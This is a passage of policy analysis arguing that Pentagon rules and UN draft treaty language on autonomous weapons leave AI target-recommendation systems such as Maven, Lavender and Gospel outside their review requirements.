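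Maven recommends targets and a person selects them, so it does not need that review. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates an officer has approved does not count as autonomous either, even if software suggested them. If Dorsey and Bo are right that targeting software influences judgement as well as assisting it, the directive omits one of the main ways machines now affect decisions to kill. Other Pentagon rules still apply, including legal review of targets and general principles for AI, but they do not require the same approval before a new targeting program is used.

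Extending the directive to all decision support would be impractical because that would include maps and spreadsheets. It could instead cover only software that nominates targets or ranks ways to attack them. Reviewers could then ask how the program handles old records, whether users know this, and how many targets an officer can properly check in an hour.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have a similar gap. The working text that governments discussed in 2025 described an autonomous weapon as one that can engage a target without a human operator's intervention. A treaty with that definition would not cover Lavender, Gospel or Maven as long as a person approved each strike, even if the approval took 20 seconds.

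In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It covers decision-support systems and calls for training that helps the people who use or approve them to understand the systems' limits and reduces the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not binding, and training does little to help when a database is out of date or an officer has no time to check.
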